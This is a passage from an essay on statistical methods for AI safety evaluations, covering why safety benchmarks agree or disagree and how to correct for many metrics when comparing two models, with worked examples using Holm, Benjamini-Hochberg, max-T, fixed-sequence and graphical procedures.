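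These results conflict less than they seem to, because a label such as "refusal" covers very different tests. One refusal benchmark is multiple-choice, and it ranks models more like other multiple-choice tests do than like refusal tests with free answers. Desai and colleagues estimated how well a shared topic and a shared answer format each predicted agreement between two benchmarks. Format had about twice the weight of topic (0.275 against 0.138). When they reduced format to whether a language model graded the benchmark, topic added nothing to the prediction. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench share both a topic and a grading method, so we can't tell from their correlation of 0.89 how much each contributes.

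The format can change a score even when the questions stay the same. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) removed the answer options from multiple-choice items in a sycophancy benchmark, and the share of non-sycophantic responses rose by 19.6 percentage points. The scoring method also changed, from extracting the chosen option to having a language model grade free text, so the gap reflects the whole procedure and not the models alone.

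To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the scoring, Khan and Hadfield-Menell took five benchmarks and applied each one's scorer to the prompts from all five, for 25 combinations. All five benchmarks base their harm categories on AI companies' usage policies. Changing the scorer typically moved a model's rate of unsafe answers more than changing the prompts did (a standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), but this held for only 8 of the 13 models, and the researchers call the result suggestive. In the most extreme case, one scorer labeled 97% of the answers to a set of prompts unsafe, and another labeled 12% of the same answers unsafe.

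The models' order also changed, mainly in the middle of the ranking, where one model moved across nine of the 13 positions. A harsh scorer can raise every model's rate without changing their order. Agreement also depended on the kind of harm. The benchmarks' rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy, perhaps because people disagree more about which answers on privacy are acceptable. Some scorers penalized any substantive explanation of how surveillance works, while others looked for usable instructions.

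Comparing topics is also a poor way to judge how far metrics overlap. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorted the prompts of five safety datasets by meaning and found six clusters, with one dataset concentrating on privacy and another on self-harm. This shows which subjects the evaluations cover, but models could still rank in the same order on all of them. *BenchScope* reports an effective dimensionality of 1.1 for an exam with 14 subjects, from biology to economics.

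Desai and colleagues cite a 2024 paper, *Safetywashing*, in which Richard Ren and colleagues reported that rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Desai and colleagues found a current example in BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark whose accuracy score agrees more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get it wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

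The way researchers summarize the answers can create or remove such a link. In R-Judge, one of the agent benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The benchmark's standard score, which rewards catching unsafe records, correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that models labeled correctly, calculated from the same answers, correlated with that test at only 0.16.

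### The choice of models matters too

A correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose two metrics each reflect readiness to refuse plus something of their own, and the standard deviation of readiness across models is three times that of the other part. The metrics then correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. In a group of similar models whose readiness varies only a third as much, the same metrics correlate at 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, because the shared trait explains less of the difference between models. This effect can't fully explain why Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found closer agreement on refusal than Desai and colleagues did, since both teams tested models from very small to very large. It matters more for a developer whose recent models all refuse at similar rates.

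The choice of models can even reverse a correlation. In *BenchScope*, a mathematics benchmark and a benchmark of multi-step reasoning correlate at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, but at −0.64 among 188 better-known models. The positive correlation arises partly because larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks. Model size doesn't explain the negative correlation, which hardly changes after adjusting for size. *BenchScope* suggests that selection or differences in training may be responsible.

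Correlations between metrics can also be unreliable when few models are tested. Wang and colleagues first tested seven models and found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even with the full set, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which company's models were left out.

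They therefore declined to infer a general "safety" factor. The median correlation among the three main safety benchmarks and two knowledge tests was 0.22, and parallel analysis of the rankings kept no factors. This seems the right decision, because with 18 models a factor analysis will produce loadings whether or not a stable trait underlies them.

Two other small studies call for the same caution. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), which for four rankings means an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs, so there was no sign of agreement. But the benchmarks test different behaviors, such as resisting hidden instructions and refusing harmful tasks, and 12 models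 are too few to rule out moderate overlap. Gringras used six models to estimate how reliably an average of four safety benchmarks would rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88.

### Working out what changed in B

For A and B, the most useful correlations come from the developer's own earlier models. The developer wants to know which metrics move together when it updates a model, whereas a leaderboard shows how models from many companies differ. The developer can record how all eight metrics changed with each past update and correlate those changes. The estimates will be rough. With 12 updates, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.87, compared with about 0.48 to 0.70 with 134 updates.

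A high correlation isn't a good reason to drop a metric. If two metrics correlate at 0.89 and their scores follow bell curves, they will still rank two randomly chosen models in opposite orders about 15% of the time. At 0.6, this happens about 30% of the time. These disagreements matter most for severe-harm assistance. It may usually fall along with direct harmful compliance, but in B it rose while direct harmful compliance fell. A developer who had dropped the severe-harm test as redundant would have missed the rise.

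Correlations from past models can only suggest that B's improvements have one cause. The developer can test this more directly by instructing A to be more cautious until it refuses as many harmless requests as B does, then rerunning the tests for harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections with new prompts. If the stricter A does as well as B on all three, B's gains probably come from refusing more, and the report should present them as one change: "B refuses more requests than A, both harmful and harmless." If B still does clearly better than the stricter A, it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

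## Correct for many metrics when none comes first

The plan for A and B puts direct harmful compliance first, but many safety reports don't rank their metrics. If a developer could build its summary around any of the eight results, all eight belong to one family and need a correction that treats them equally. Most such corrections start from a list of p-values, while the max-T method works from the scores on each prompt. No correction can repair a faulty comparison, so the evaluator has to get each comparison right first.

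### Getting a single comparison right

A and B usually answer the same prompts, and some prompts are hard for both. As Miller showed in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), the evaluator can therefore gain precision by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt and working only with these differences:

standard error = √(variance of the differences / number of prompts)

In the deception evaluation, A gave 110 misleading answers to 1,000 questions and B gave 94. The p-value of 0.24 treats these as two unrelated samples. Suppose instead that both models answered the same questions and that both misled on 60 of them. A alone then misled on 50 questions and B alone on 34, and the comparison depends only on those 84. The standard error drops from 13.5 to 9.2 per 1,000 and the p-value from 0.24 to 0.08. (None of the corrections below would treat 0.08 differently, so the example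 keeps the original figure.)

Related prompts have the opposite effect, because they make a comparison look more precise than it is. Evaluators often write jailbreaks by putting many harmful requests into the same few templates, and if B happens to resist one template it will do well on a whole group of prompts. Miller's remedy is to treat each group, or cluster, as the unit. The evaluator subtracts the average difference from each prompt's difference, adds up the results within each cluster and squares the totals:

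standard error = √(sum of the squared cluster totals) / number of prompts

Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's score on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was about three times the naive one. Even a mild correlation can change a conclusion. Suppose the 1,000 jailbreak prompts come from 50 templates with 20 requests each, and the differences within a template correlate at 0.1. The correct standard error is then √(1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 1.7 times the naive one. If B's p-value of 0.011 on jailbreaks was calculated without accounting for the templates, the correct value would be about 0.14.

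Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster. Five answers to each of 200 prompts are not 1,000 independent observations, so the evaluator should average each prompt's five scores first. The extra answers still reduce the variance. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts. Compared with one answer per prompt, two cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts.

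A language model often grades the answers, and it can be wrong too. If it favors B's style, adding prompts makes the estimated difference more precise but doesn't remove the bias. A grader that is equally harsh on both models does less damage, since a constant bias cancels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many kinds of flawed grader. Tests on the raw grades gave false positives 15% to 17% of the time on average, depending on the test, instead of 5%. Corrected tests, which use a random sample of answers graded by people to estimate and remove the grader's bias, brought the average rates down to between 4.4% and 5.3%.

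Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's approach to any number of models by writing each score as a sum:

score = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the prompt + noise

With two models, this gives the same result as Miller's paired test, and a further term handles clusters. The prompt term is easy to leave out. In a comparison of six models on 1,497 exam questions, Mandujano Reyes at first included a term for each question's subject but not the prompt term. Adding it reduced the standard error of a difference from 0.0157 to 0.0130. Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly on paired tests before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did after it.

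### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with alpha/m, which is 0.00625 for eight metrics. If B is truly unchanged on u of the m metrics, each of those has at most an alpha/m chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is no more than the sum of these chances, u × alpha/m, which is at most alpha. This limit holds however the metrics are correlated. The FDA also lets drug makers split alpha unequally if they fix the shares in advance, for instance giving four endpoints 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of it.

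Holm's procedure has the same first threshold but relaxes it after each success:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with alpha/m. If it is larger than that, stop and declare nothing significant.
3. Otherwise declare that result significant and compare the next p-value with alpha/(m − 1), the one after with alpha/(m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first failure. That result and all those with larger p-values are not significant.

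Even with the looser thresholds, the chance of any false positive is at most alpha. To see why, suppose again that B is unchanged on u metrics, and take the first of them that the evaluator wrongly declares significant. Every earlier success was a real difference, and there are only m − u of those. At least u metrics therefore remained to be tested, so the threshold was at most alpha/u. A false positive can occur only if one of the u unchanged metrics has a p-value of alpha/u or less, and the chance of that is at most u × alpha/u, which is alpha.

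Holm therefore needs no more assumptions than Bonferroni and finds at least as many differences. Bonferroni is still useful for confidence intervals, because Holm has no equally simple ones. With eight metrics, the evaluator extends each interval to 2.73 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96, and all eight intervals will simultaneously contain their true differences at least 95% of the time.

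### Hochberg

Hochberg's procedure uses Holm's thresholds but starts from the other end:

1. Compare the largest p-value with alpha, the second largest with alpha/2, the third largest with alpha/3, and so on.
2. Stop at the first success. Declare that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

Suppose a report has two metrics, with p-values of 0.040 and 0.045. Holm's method compares 0.040 with 0.025 and declares neither result significant. Hochberg's method compares 0.045 with 0.05 and declares both significant. This extra power depends on an assumption about how the tests are correlated. According to the FDA, Hochberg's method controls the family-wise error rate for independent tests and usually for positively correlated ones, but not for some negatively correlated ones.

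### Benjamini-Hochberg and Benjamini-Yekutieli

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and number them 1 to m.
2. Find the highest rank k at which the p-value is at most k × alpha/m.
3. Declare that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

The thresholds come from estimating the share of significant results that are false positives. If an evaluator calls every p-value below t significant, chance will produce at most about m × t false positives. If k results are significant, false positives make up roughly m × t/k of them. Setting this share equal to alpha gives t = k × alpha/m.

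The procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below alpha when the tests are independent, and also under a kind of positive dependence in which a high value on one test makes high values on the others more likely. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version makes no assumption about dependence, but it is stricter because it divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m, which is about 2.72 for eight metrics.

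### The eight metrics after correction

The table below sorts the eight metrics by p-value. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0063 in every row, after rounding.

| Metric | p-value | Holm and Hochberg threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful compliance | 0.004 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0023 |
| Jailbreak success | 0.011 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.0046 |
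| Over-refusal (worse) | 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 | 0.0069 |
| Prompt-injection success | 0.030 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | 0.0092 |
| Sycophancy | 0.045 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 | 0.0115 |
| Deception | 0.24 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 | 0.0138 |
| Severe-harm assistance (worse) | 0.26 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 | 0.0161 |
| Self-harm replies | 0.38 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0184 |
| Significant results | 5 uncorrected | 1 | 2 | 0 |

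Five results are significant without correction, but only direct harmful compliance remains significant under Bonferroni, Holm or Hochberg. Holm relaxes the threshold for jailbreaks to 0.0071, but their p-value of 0.011 is still above it. Hochberg works up from the bottom row, and no p-value meets its threshold until the top row.

Benjamini-Hochberg also keeps the jailbreak result, because its second threshold is 0.0125. Over-refusal narrowly misses the third threshold, at 0.020 against 0.0188. Under this procedure, whether one metric's result is significant can depend heavily on another metric's p-value. If the p-value for sycophancy had been 0.031 instead of 0.045, it would have met the fifth threshold. All five results would have been significant, including over-refusal and prompt injection, even though the evidence on those two would not have changed.

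Benjamini-Yekutieli keeps no results here because its first threshold is well below Bonferroni's. Holm is a better choice because it keeps one result and gives the same protection under any dependence. Limiting the chance of any false positive to 5%, as Holm does, also limits the expected share of false positives among the kept results to 5%. Benjamini-Yekutieli's thresholds exceed Bonferroni's only from the third row down, so it is more useful for long lists in which many differences are real.

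All five corrections also discard the evidence that B refuses more harmless requests, so a developer who is looking for harm needs different rules.

### Refusal, over-refusal and negative dependence

Negative dependence means that luck that makes B look better on one metric makes it look worse on another. Refusal and over-refusal are candidates. Their trade-off across models matters if the claim is about B's training method, because a training run that happened to produce more refusals would lower harmful compliance but raise over-refusal. It doesn't matter when comparing two fixed models using separate prompts for each metric.

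Hochberg and Benjamini-Hochberg have the same thresholds for two metrics. If we use one-sided tests of whether B is better on these two metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, both procedures declare an improvement when either p-value is below 2.5% or both are below 5%. If B is unchanged on both metrics and the tests are independent, this happens exactly 5% of the time. Negative dependence makes it rarer for both p-values to be below 2.5%, so false positives that would have occurred in the same report occur in separate ones, and the rate rises above 5%.

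For jointly normal test statistics, the excess over 5% is less than 0.07 percentage points. The worst possible dependence would give a rate of 7.5% (5% × (1 + 1/2)), and the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction accounts for that worst case.

The p-values for A and B are two-sided, so the sign of a correlation matters less. The developer could turn a negative correlation into a positive one, without changing the two-sided p-value, by counting the harmless requests that each model answers instead of those it refuses. But positive correlations don't guarantee control for two-sided tests either. Hochberg's procedure relies on Simes's 1986 inequality. Zhang (2026), in *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests*, proved this inequality for three two-sided tests at the 5% level, whatever their correlations. For eight tests, Zhang's proof covers only significance levels below some unknown value.

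For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that Benjamini-Hochberg controlled the false discovery rate for two-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, however those statistics were correlated. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this with a counterexample and proof that GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. In the counterexample, 96% of the tests have no real difference, and one shared random factor affects every test. At some values, this factor pushes the statistics of the tests with no real difference away from zero and pulls the others toward zero. As a result, the false discovery rate is above 1.04% when the evaluator has set it at 1%.

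That excess is small, and *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) proves that evaluators can make the true rate as low as they want by choosing a low enough nominal rate. The false discovery rate is an average over many possible data sets, which matters more for a safety report. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 tests, 90% of them with no real difference, at a nominal rate of 10%. On average, about 9% of the significant results were false. But with typical correlations of only 0.1, that share had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across data sets. Readers of a single report therefore can't assume that the share of its significant results that are false matches the stated rate.

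### Max-T for metrics scored on the same transcripts

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst case, in which false positives never occur together. If a developer scores all eight metrics on the same conversations, false positives will often occur together, and a less strict threshold is enough. The max-T method of Westfall and Young estimates that threshold from the data. Suppose A and B respond to the same 1,000 prompts and the developer scores every transcript on all eight metrics:

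1. For each prompt, subtract A's eight scores from B's.
2. For each metric, divide the average difference by its standard error and drop the sign. This gives eight ratios.
3. Toss a coin for each prompt. If it lands heads, reverse the signs of all eight differences, as if the two models had swapped transcripts.
4. Recompute the eight ratios and record the largest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 10,000 times, to see how large the biggest ratio gets when the models are interchangeable.
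6. Take the metric with the largest actual ratio. Its adjusted p-value is the share of recorded maxima that are at least as large, counting the actual result as one more repetition.
7. If that p-value is at most alpha, set the metric aside and repeat the comparison for the next one, using the largest ratio among the remaining seven. Stop at the first failure.

Reversing all eight differences together preserves the correlations between metrics. If the prompts come in clusters, the developer should toss one coin per cluster.

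For B's jailbreak result, Holm multiplies the p-value of 0.011 by seven, the number of metrics remaining, which gives an adjusted p-value of 0.077. If the errors of the eight comparisons correlate at 0.6, max-T would give about 0.054, still above the 0.05 threshold. At a correlation of 0.8 it would give about 0.039, and B would have a second significant improvement.

Max-T improves little on Holm when each metric has its own prompts, because the errors are then independent. The adjusted p-value for jailbreaks would be 1 − (1 − 0.011)⁷, or 0.075, compared with 0.077 under Holm. Most safety reports combine separate benchmarks, so max-T would help them little unless they also score several behaviors in the same transcripts.

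Using coin tosses assumes that, if nothing has changed, a difference in B's favor is as likely as an equally large one in A's favor. FDA warns that resampling methods like this one usually need large samples, and that false positives may increase if the two groups' results have differently shaped distributions. Very rare outcomes, such as severe-harm assistance, are a particular concern because a few transcripts determine the ratio.

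### Simulations and software

Arawjo simulated 3 to 20 groups, such as models or prompts, scored on the same items, and tested eleven ways of handling multiple comparisons, including no correction. These simulations compare several models on one metric, whereas a safety report usually compares two models on several metrics. The table gives rates averaged over sample sizes from 15 to 1,000 items. Power is the chance of finding a significant difference between the truly best group and every other group.

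| Correction | False positives, pass/fail scores | Power, pass/fail scores | False positives, continuous scores | Power, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Hochberg | 2.3% | 22.0% | 3.2% | 40.6% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall-Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% |
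| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% |

The methods that control the family-wise error rate differ in power by only about two percentage points. Hochberg's advantage over Holm is a tenth of a point, which hardly justifies the extra assumption. Benjamini-Hochberg has more power, and its false positive rate looks just as low, probably because Arawjo measured false positives in simulations without any real differences, where the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. When some differences are real, Benjamini-Hochberg can produce at least one false positive much more often.

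Arawjo's Python package, evalstats, uses Romano-Wolf, a resampling method closely related to max-T, when there are at least 30 items. For smaller samples it uses Shaffer's procedure, a version of Holm's that takes account of logical links between comparisons. For example, if models A and B differ, a third model can't be equal to both. Comparisons of two models on eight metrics have no such links, so Shaffer's procedure is then the same as Holm's.

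Arawjo also advises against Romano-Wolf for pass/fail scores when any group has fewer than five cases of the rarer outcome. Model A, with two severe-harm successes, would fall under this exception. Westfall-Young's false positive rate came closest to the intended 5% overall, but it reached 6.9% for pass/fail scores with 50 items. Arawjo rejects Westfall-Young partly because it takes about half a second per analysis for continuous scores, which matters in a large simulation but not for a single safety report.

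Another Python library, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), takes a table of scores for each prompt and model. It runs paired tests, computes clustered confidence intervals and applies the Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all pairs of models. With 100 metrics, its permutation tests need more than 1,000 random shuffles, because 1,000 can't give a p-value below about 0.001 and Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0005.

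Chandrahas used evalci to reanalyze the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant. Hochberg's correction would probably have found all three significant, along with every other gap, because even the largest of the 36 uncorrected p-values is below 0.05 under a bell-curve approximation. The approximation puts the p-values for the three gaps at about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029. Holm is safer here because comparisons that share models have a mixture of positive and negative correlations.

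### Which error rate to control

A developer should control the family-wise error rate if it might base a claim on any single result. For a family of eight metrics, Holm is a good default, and max-T is an alternative when the metrics share transcripts. The developer of B could then claim an improvement on direct harmful compliance and describe the other differences without basing claims on them.

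The false discovery rate suits screening. Suppose a developer has 200 scores for different languages and types of harm and wants to know which deserve a closer look. A few false leads do little harm if the developer tests each one again on new prompts, whereas Holm might leave almost nothing to follow up. *ProactBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of how well AI models anticipate what users need, tested 36 correlations between benchmarks across 16 models. Of the six that linked one of its new measures to existing benchmarks, three survived Benjamini-Hochberg and none survived Holm.

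The false discovery rate is a poor basis for a headline because it applies to the whole list of significant results, so a developer who picks one result can't claim a 5% error rate for it. Adding easy successes also makes it easier for doubtful results to pass. Suppose B's developer adds twelve metrics on which B is obviously better, all with p-values below 0.0001. Benjamini-Hochberg now covers 20 metrics, and its threshold at the sixteenth rank is 0.04. Prompt injection (p = 0.030) and the rise in over-refusal both become significant. Under Holm, the twelve new metrics pass first and the original eight keep the same thresholds, so direct harmful compliance is still the only one of those eight that passes.

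## Test metrics in order of importance

Holm's procedure treats all eight metrics alike, and it allowed B's developer one claim, on direct harmful compliance. A developer that ranks its metrics before the evaluation can often claim more from the same results, because it can test each metric at the full 5%. But one failure near the top of the ranking rules out every claim below it. With the p-values for A and B, some rankings allow four claims and others allow none.

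### The fixed sequence

The simplest ranked method is the fixed sequence:

1. Before the evaluation, write down the metrics in order.
2. Test the first one at the full alpha of 5%.
3. If B is significantly better, claim that improvement and test the next metric, again at 5%.
4. Stop at the first metric on which B is not significantly better. Claim nothing for that metric or for any below it.

Suppose the developer had put direct harmful compliance first, then jailbreaks, prompt injection, sycophancy and deception, with the other three metrics at the end.

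| Position | Metric | p-value | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct harmful compliance | 0.004 | 0.05 | Claim, continue |
| 2 | Jailbreak success | 0.011 | 0.05 | Claim, continue |
| 3 | Prompt-injection success | 0.030 | 0.05 | Claim, continue |
| 4 | Sycophancy | 0.045 | 0.05 | Claim, continue |
| 5 | Deception | 0.24 | 0.05 | Stop |

This gives four claims. Over-refusal would have stopped the sequence wherever it stood, despite its p-value of 0.020, because B got worse on it.

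The developer can test each metric in order at 5% without a Holm or Bonferroni correction, as long as testing stops at the first metric that shows no significant improvement. Under this rule, the first false claim can only come from the first metric in the order on which B is really no better than A. The chance that this metric shows a significant improvement by luck is at most 2.5%, half of the two-sided 5%. The chance of one or more false improvements in the whole sequence is therefore also at most 2.5%, however the metrics are correlated.

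The sycophancy claim is still the weakest of the four. Its p-value is 0.045 whichever testing plan is used, which is modest evidence. But the developer could no longer pick it out as the best of eight results, because three other metrics had to succeed first. Testing in sequence also doesn't show whether the claims have separate causes.

The method has more power for metrics near the top of the list. Suppose B has truly improved on four independent metrics, and each test has 80% power at the 5% level. The developer will claim the first improvement 80% of the time, the second 64%, the third 51% and the fourth 41%. With Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0125, it would claim each of them about 62% of the time. Testing in sequence therefore has more power than Bonferroni for the first two metrics and less for the last two, so it suits a developer that cares much more about some claims than others.

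### What the wrong order costs

Suppose the developer had instead started with severe-harm assistance, reasonably, because it matters most. B did worse on that metric, with a p-value of 0.26. The sequence would stop there, and the developer could not claim a result on any metric, including direct harmful compliance.

Half of the possible orders of the eight metrics allow no claims, because they begin with one of the four metrics on which B didn't significantly improve. Only one order in 70 allows all four claims. A developer that chose the order after seeing the results could always find such an order by sorting the metrics by p-value and moving over-refusal to the end. It would then claim every improvement with a p-value below 0.05, just as it would with no correction. With eight independent tests, the chance of claiming at least one false improvement would be 18%.

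The order of the metrics has to be recorded and dated before anyone sees the results. EMEA accepts ranked tests without dividing alpha, but only if the trial protocol already contains the ranking. One of its examples is a treatment for heart attacks, where the first objective is to reduce deaths and the second is to prevent other serious events.

Testing in a fixed order can waste strong evidence, even when the order is chosen honestly. FDA describes a trial with a p-value of 0.59 on the first endpoint and 0.001 on the second. Under a fixed sequence, the second result is not statistically significant because the first failed. FDA acknowledges that Bonferroni, a cruder method, would have shown an effect, since 0.001 is well below its threshold of 0.025.

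The FDA replies that ignoring the first result would bring the multiplicity problem back. Even switching to Bonferroni only when the sequence fails would raise the false positive rate for two independent tests from 5% to 7.4%. Bonferroni is a good choice for this trial, but the researchers have to choose it beforehand.

I think the reply is right about the claim, but a p-value of 0.001 is still worth following up. A model's developer can treat it like any other unplanned finding and repeat the test on new prompts. Repeating a test is easier for AI evaluators than for drug companies, which may need years and thousands of patients for a second trial.

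A developer that fears an early failure can also set aside some alpha for later tests before testing begins, which statisticians call a fallback procedure. It might test severe-harm assistance at 1% and reserve 4% for the sequence that starts with direct harmful compliance. B would fail the first test but pass on direct harmful compliance, jailbreaks and prompt injection, all with p-values below 0.04, and then narrowly fail on sycophancy, at 0.045. This plan controls the error rate, but readers may not like that it lets the developer announce three improvements after a bad result on the most serious metric.

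### Gates between groups of metrics

Gatekeeping plans group metrics into families and set a condition for moving from one family to the next. In what FDA calls serial gatekeeping, every test in the first family has to succeed. The developer can then test the second family at the full 5% significance level, using any method that controls the family-wise error rate.

The one-page plan for A and B works this way. Its first family is direct harmful compliance and the two guardrails. If B passes all three tests, the developer can apply Holm to the two secondary metrics. Both pass, jailbreaks with a p-value of 0.011 against a threshold of 0.025 and prompt injection with 0.030 against 0.05, so the developer can make three claims in all. If B fails on either guardrail, the developer can't make any of them.

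Parallel gatekeeping requires only one success in the first family. Suppose direct harmful compliance and jailbreaks form that family and each gets half of alpha, or 0.025. If only one succeeds, its 0.025 moves to the second family and the other half is lost. B succeeds on both, so the full 0.05 moves to prompt injection and sycophancy. If the plan uses Holm there, neither passes, because the smaller p-value, 0.030, is above the first threshold of 0.025. The developer is left with two claims. If the plan had instead tested prompt injection and then sycophancy in a fixed sequence, both would have passed.

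Ordinary Holm doesn't work in the first family of a parallel plan. After one success, Holm gives all the alpha to the remaining metric. If that metric fails, no alpha is left for the second family. FDA mentions a "truncated" version of Holm, which gives the remaining metric only part of the released alpha and saves the rest for the second family.

For safety metrics, a parallel gate makes sense if a developer would be content with progress on either of two metrics. Guardrails need a serial gate, because success on over-refusal would open a parallel gate even if severe-harm assistance had risen.

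### Moving alpha along a graph

A graph can show all these plans in the same form. Frank Bretz and colleagues published the method in 2009, and another group developed it independently. Each metric is a point with its own share of alpha, and the shares add up to 5%. Arrows show where a metric's alpha goes if the developer can claim an improvement on that metric. An arrow with a weight of 0.5 carries half of the metric's alpha.

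In this plan for A and B, direct harmful compliance and jailbreaks start with 0.025 each, and prompt injection and sycophancy start with 0. Arrows of weight 0.5 run from direct harmful compliance to jailbreaks and back, and from each of them to prompt injection. An arrow of weight 1 runs from prompt injection to sycophancy.

The developer looks for any metric with a p-value at or below its current share of alpha, claims that improvement, and removes the metric from the graph. It then makes two updates. First, it moves the metric's alpha along the outgoing arrows:

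new alpha of Y = old alpha of Y + alpha of the removed metric × weight of its arrow to Y

Second, it reconnects the arrows that ran through the removed metric. If R is the removed metric, and X and Y are any two that remain:

new weight from X to Y = (X to Y + X to R × R to Y) / (1 − X to R × R to X)

The numerator adds the route through R to the direct route. The denominator accounts for alpha that would have gone from X to R and straight back to X.

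**Direct harmful compliance.** Its p-value of 0.004 is below 0.025, so the developer claims the improvement. Half of the 0.025 goes to jailbreaks and half to prompt injection:

jailbreaks: 0.025 + 0.025 × 0.5 = 0.0375

prompt injection: 0 + 0.025 × 0.5 = 0.0125

The arrow from jailbreaks to prompt injection also changes:

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 / 0.75 = 1

Alpha from the jailbreak test can now go only to prompt injection, so the arrow from jailbreaks to prompt injection has a weight of 1. The arrow from prompt injection to sycophancy stays at 1.

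**Jailbreak success.** The p-value of 0.011 is below this metric's alpha of 0.0375, so all of that alpha goes to prompt injection, which now has 0.0125 + 0.0375 = 0.05. The arrow from prompt injection to sycophancy still has a weight of 1.

**Prompt-injection success.** The p-value of 0.030 is below 0.05, and the whole 0.05 moves to sycophancy.

**Sycophancy.** The p-value of 0.045 is below 0.05, which gives the fourth claim.

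| Stage | Direct compliance | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first claim | Claimed | 0.0375 | 0.0125 | 0 |
| After the second | Claimed | Claimed | 0.05 | 0 |
| After the third | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | 0.05 |
| After the fourth | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed |

The developer could have started with jailbreaks, since 0.011 is also below 0.025. Bretz, Posch and colleagues (2011), in *Graphical approaches for multiple comparison procedures*, note that the final decisions are the same whichever eligible metric is tested first.

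The family-wise error rate stays at or below 5% for much the same reason as in Holm's procedure. If the developer has already claimed every metric on which B really changed, the thresholds of the remaining metrics add up to at most 5%, so the chance that luck alone puts any of their p-values below its threshold is at most 5%. Their thresholds were the same or lower at every earlier stage, because an update never reduces the alpha of a metric that is still in the graph.

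The graph and the fixed sequence both allow four claims here, but they can differ on other results. If the p-value for direct harmful compliance had been 0.20, the fixed sequence would have stopped at the first test. The graph would still have allowed a claim about jailbreaks, but not about prompt injection, which would have been tested at a level of only 0.0125. If direct harmful compliance and jailbreaks had both had p-values of 0.03, the fixed sequence would have allowed both claims and the graph would have allowed neither.

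This graph also leaves a little alpha unused because sycophancy has no outgoing arrow. FDA recommends that the weights leaving each point add up to 1. An arrow from sycophancy back to direct harmful compliance would allow that metric to be tested again, at the full 0.05, if it had failed at first and the other three had passed.

More elaborate graphs can prevent a failure in one line of claims from blocking another. Bretz and colleagues give the example of a drug tested at two doses, each with a primary and a secondary endpoint. Each dose starts with half of alpha, and researchers can test its secondary endpoint only after success on its primary one. If both succeed, that dose's alpha passes to the other dose. An AI developer could treat a model's chat and agent versions like the two doses.

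Graphs like this are less helpful for showing the size of a change. Bretz and colleagues say that the confidence intervals that match these tests are often uninformative. A safety report can use the graph to decide which claims to make and print ordinary 95% intervals, labeled as such, beside those claims.

### CAPRICORN

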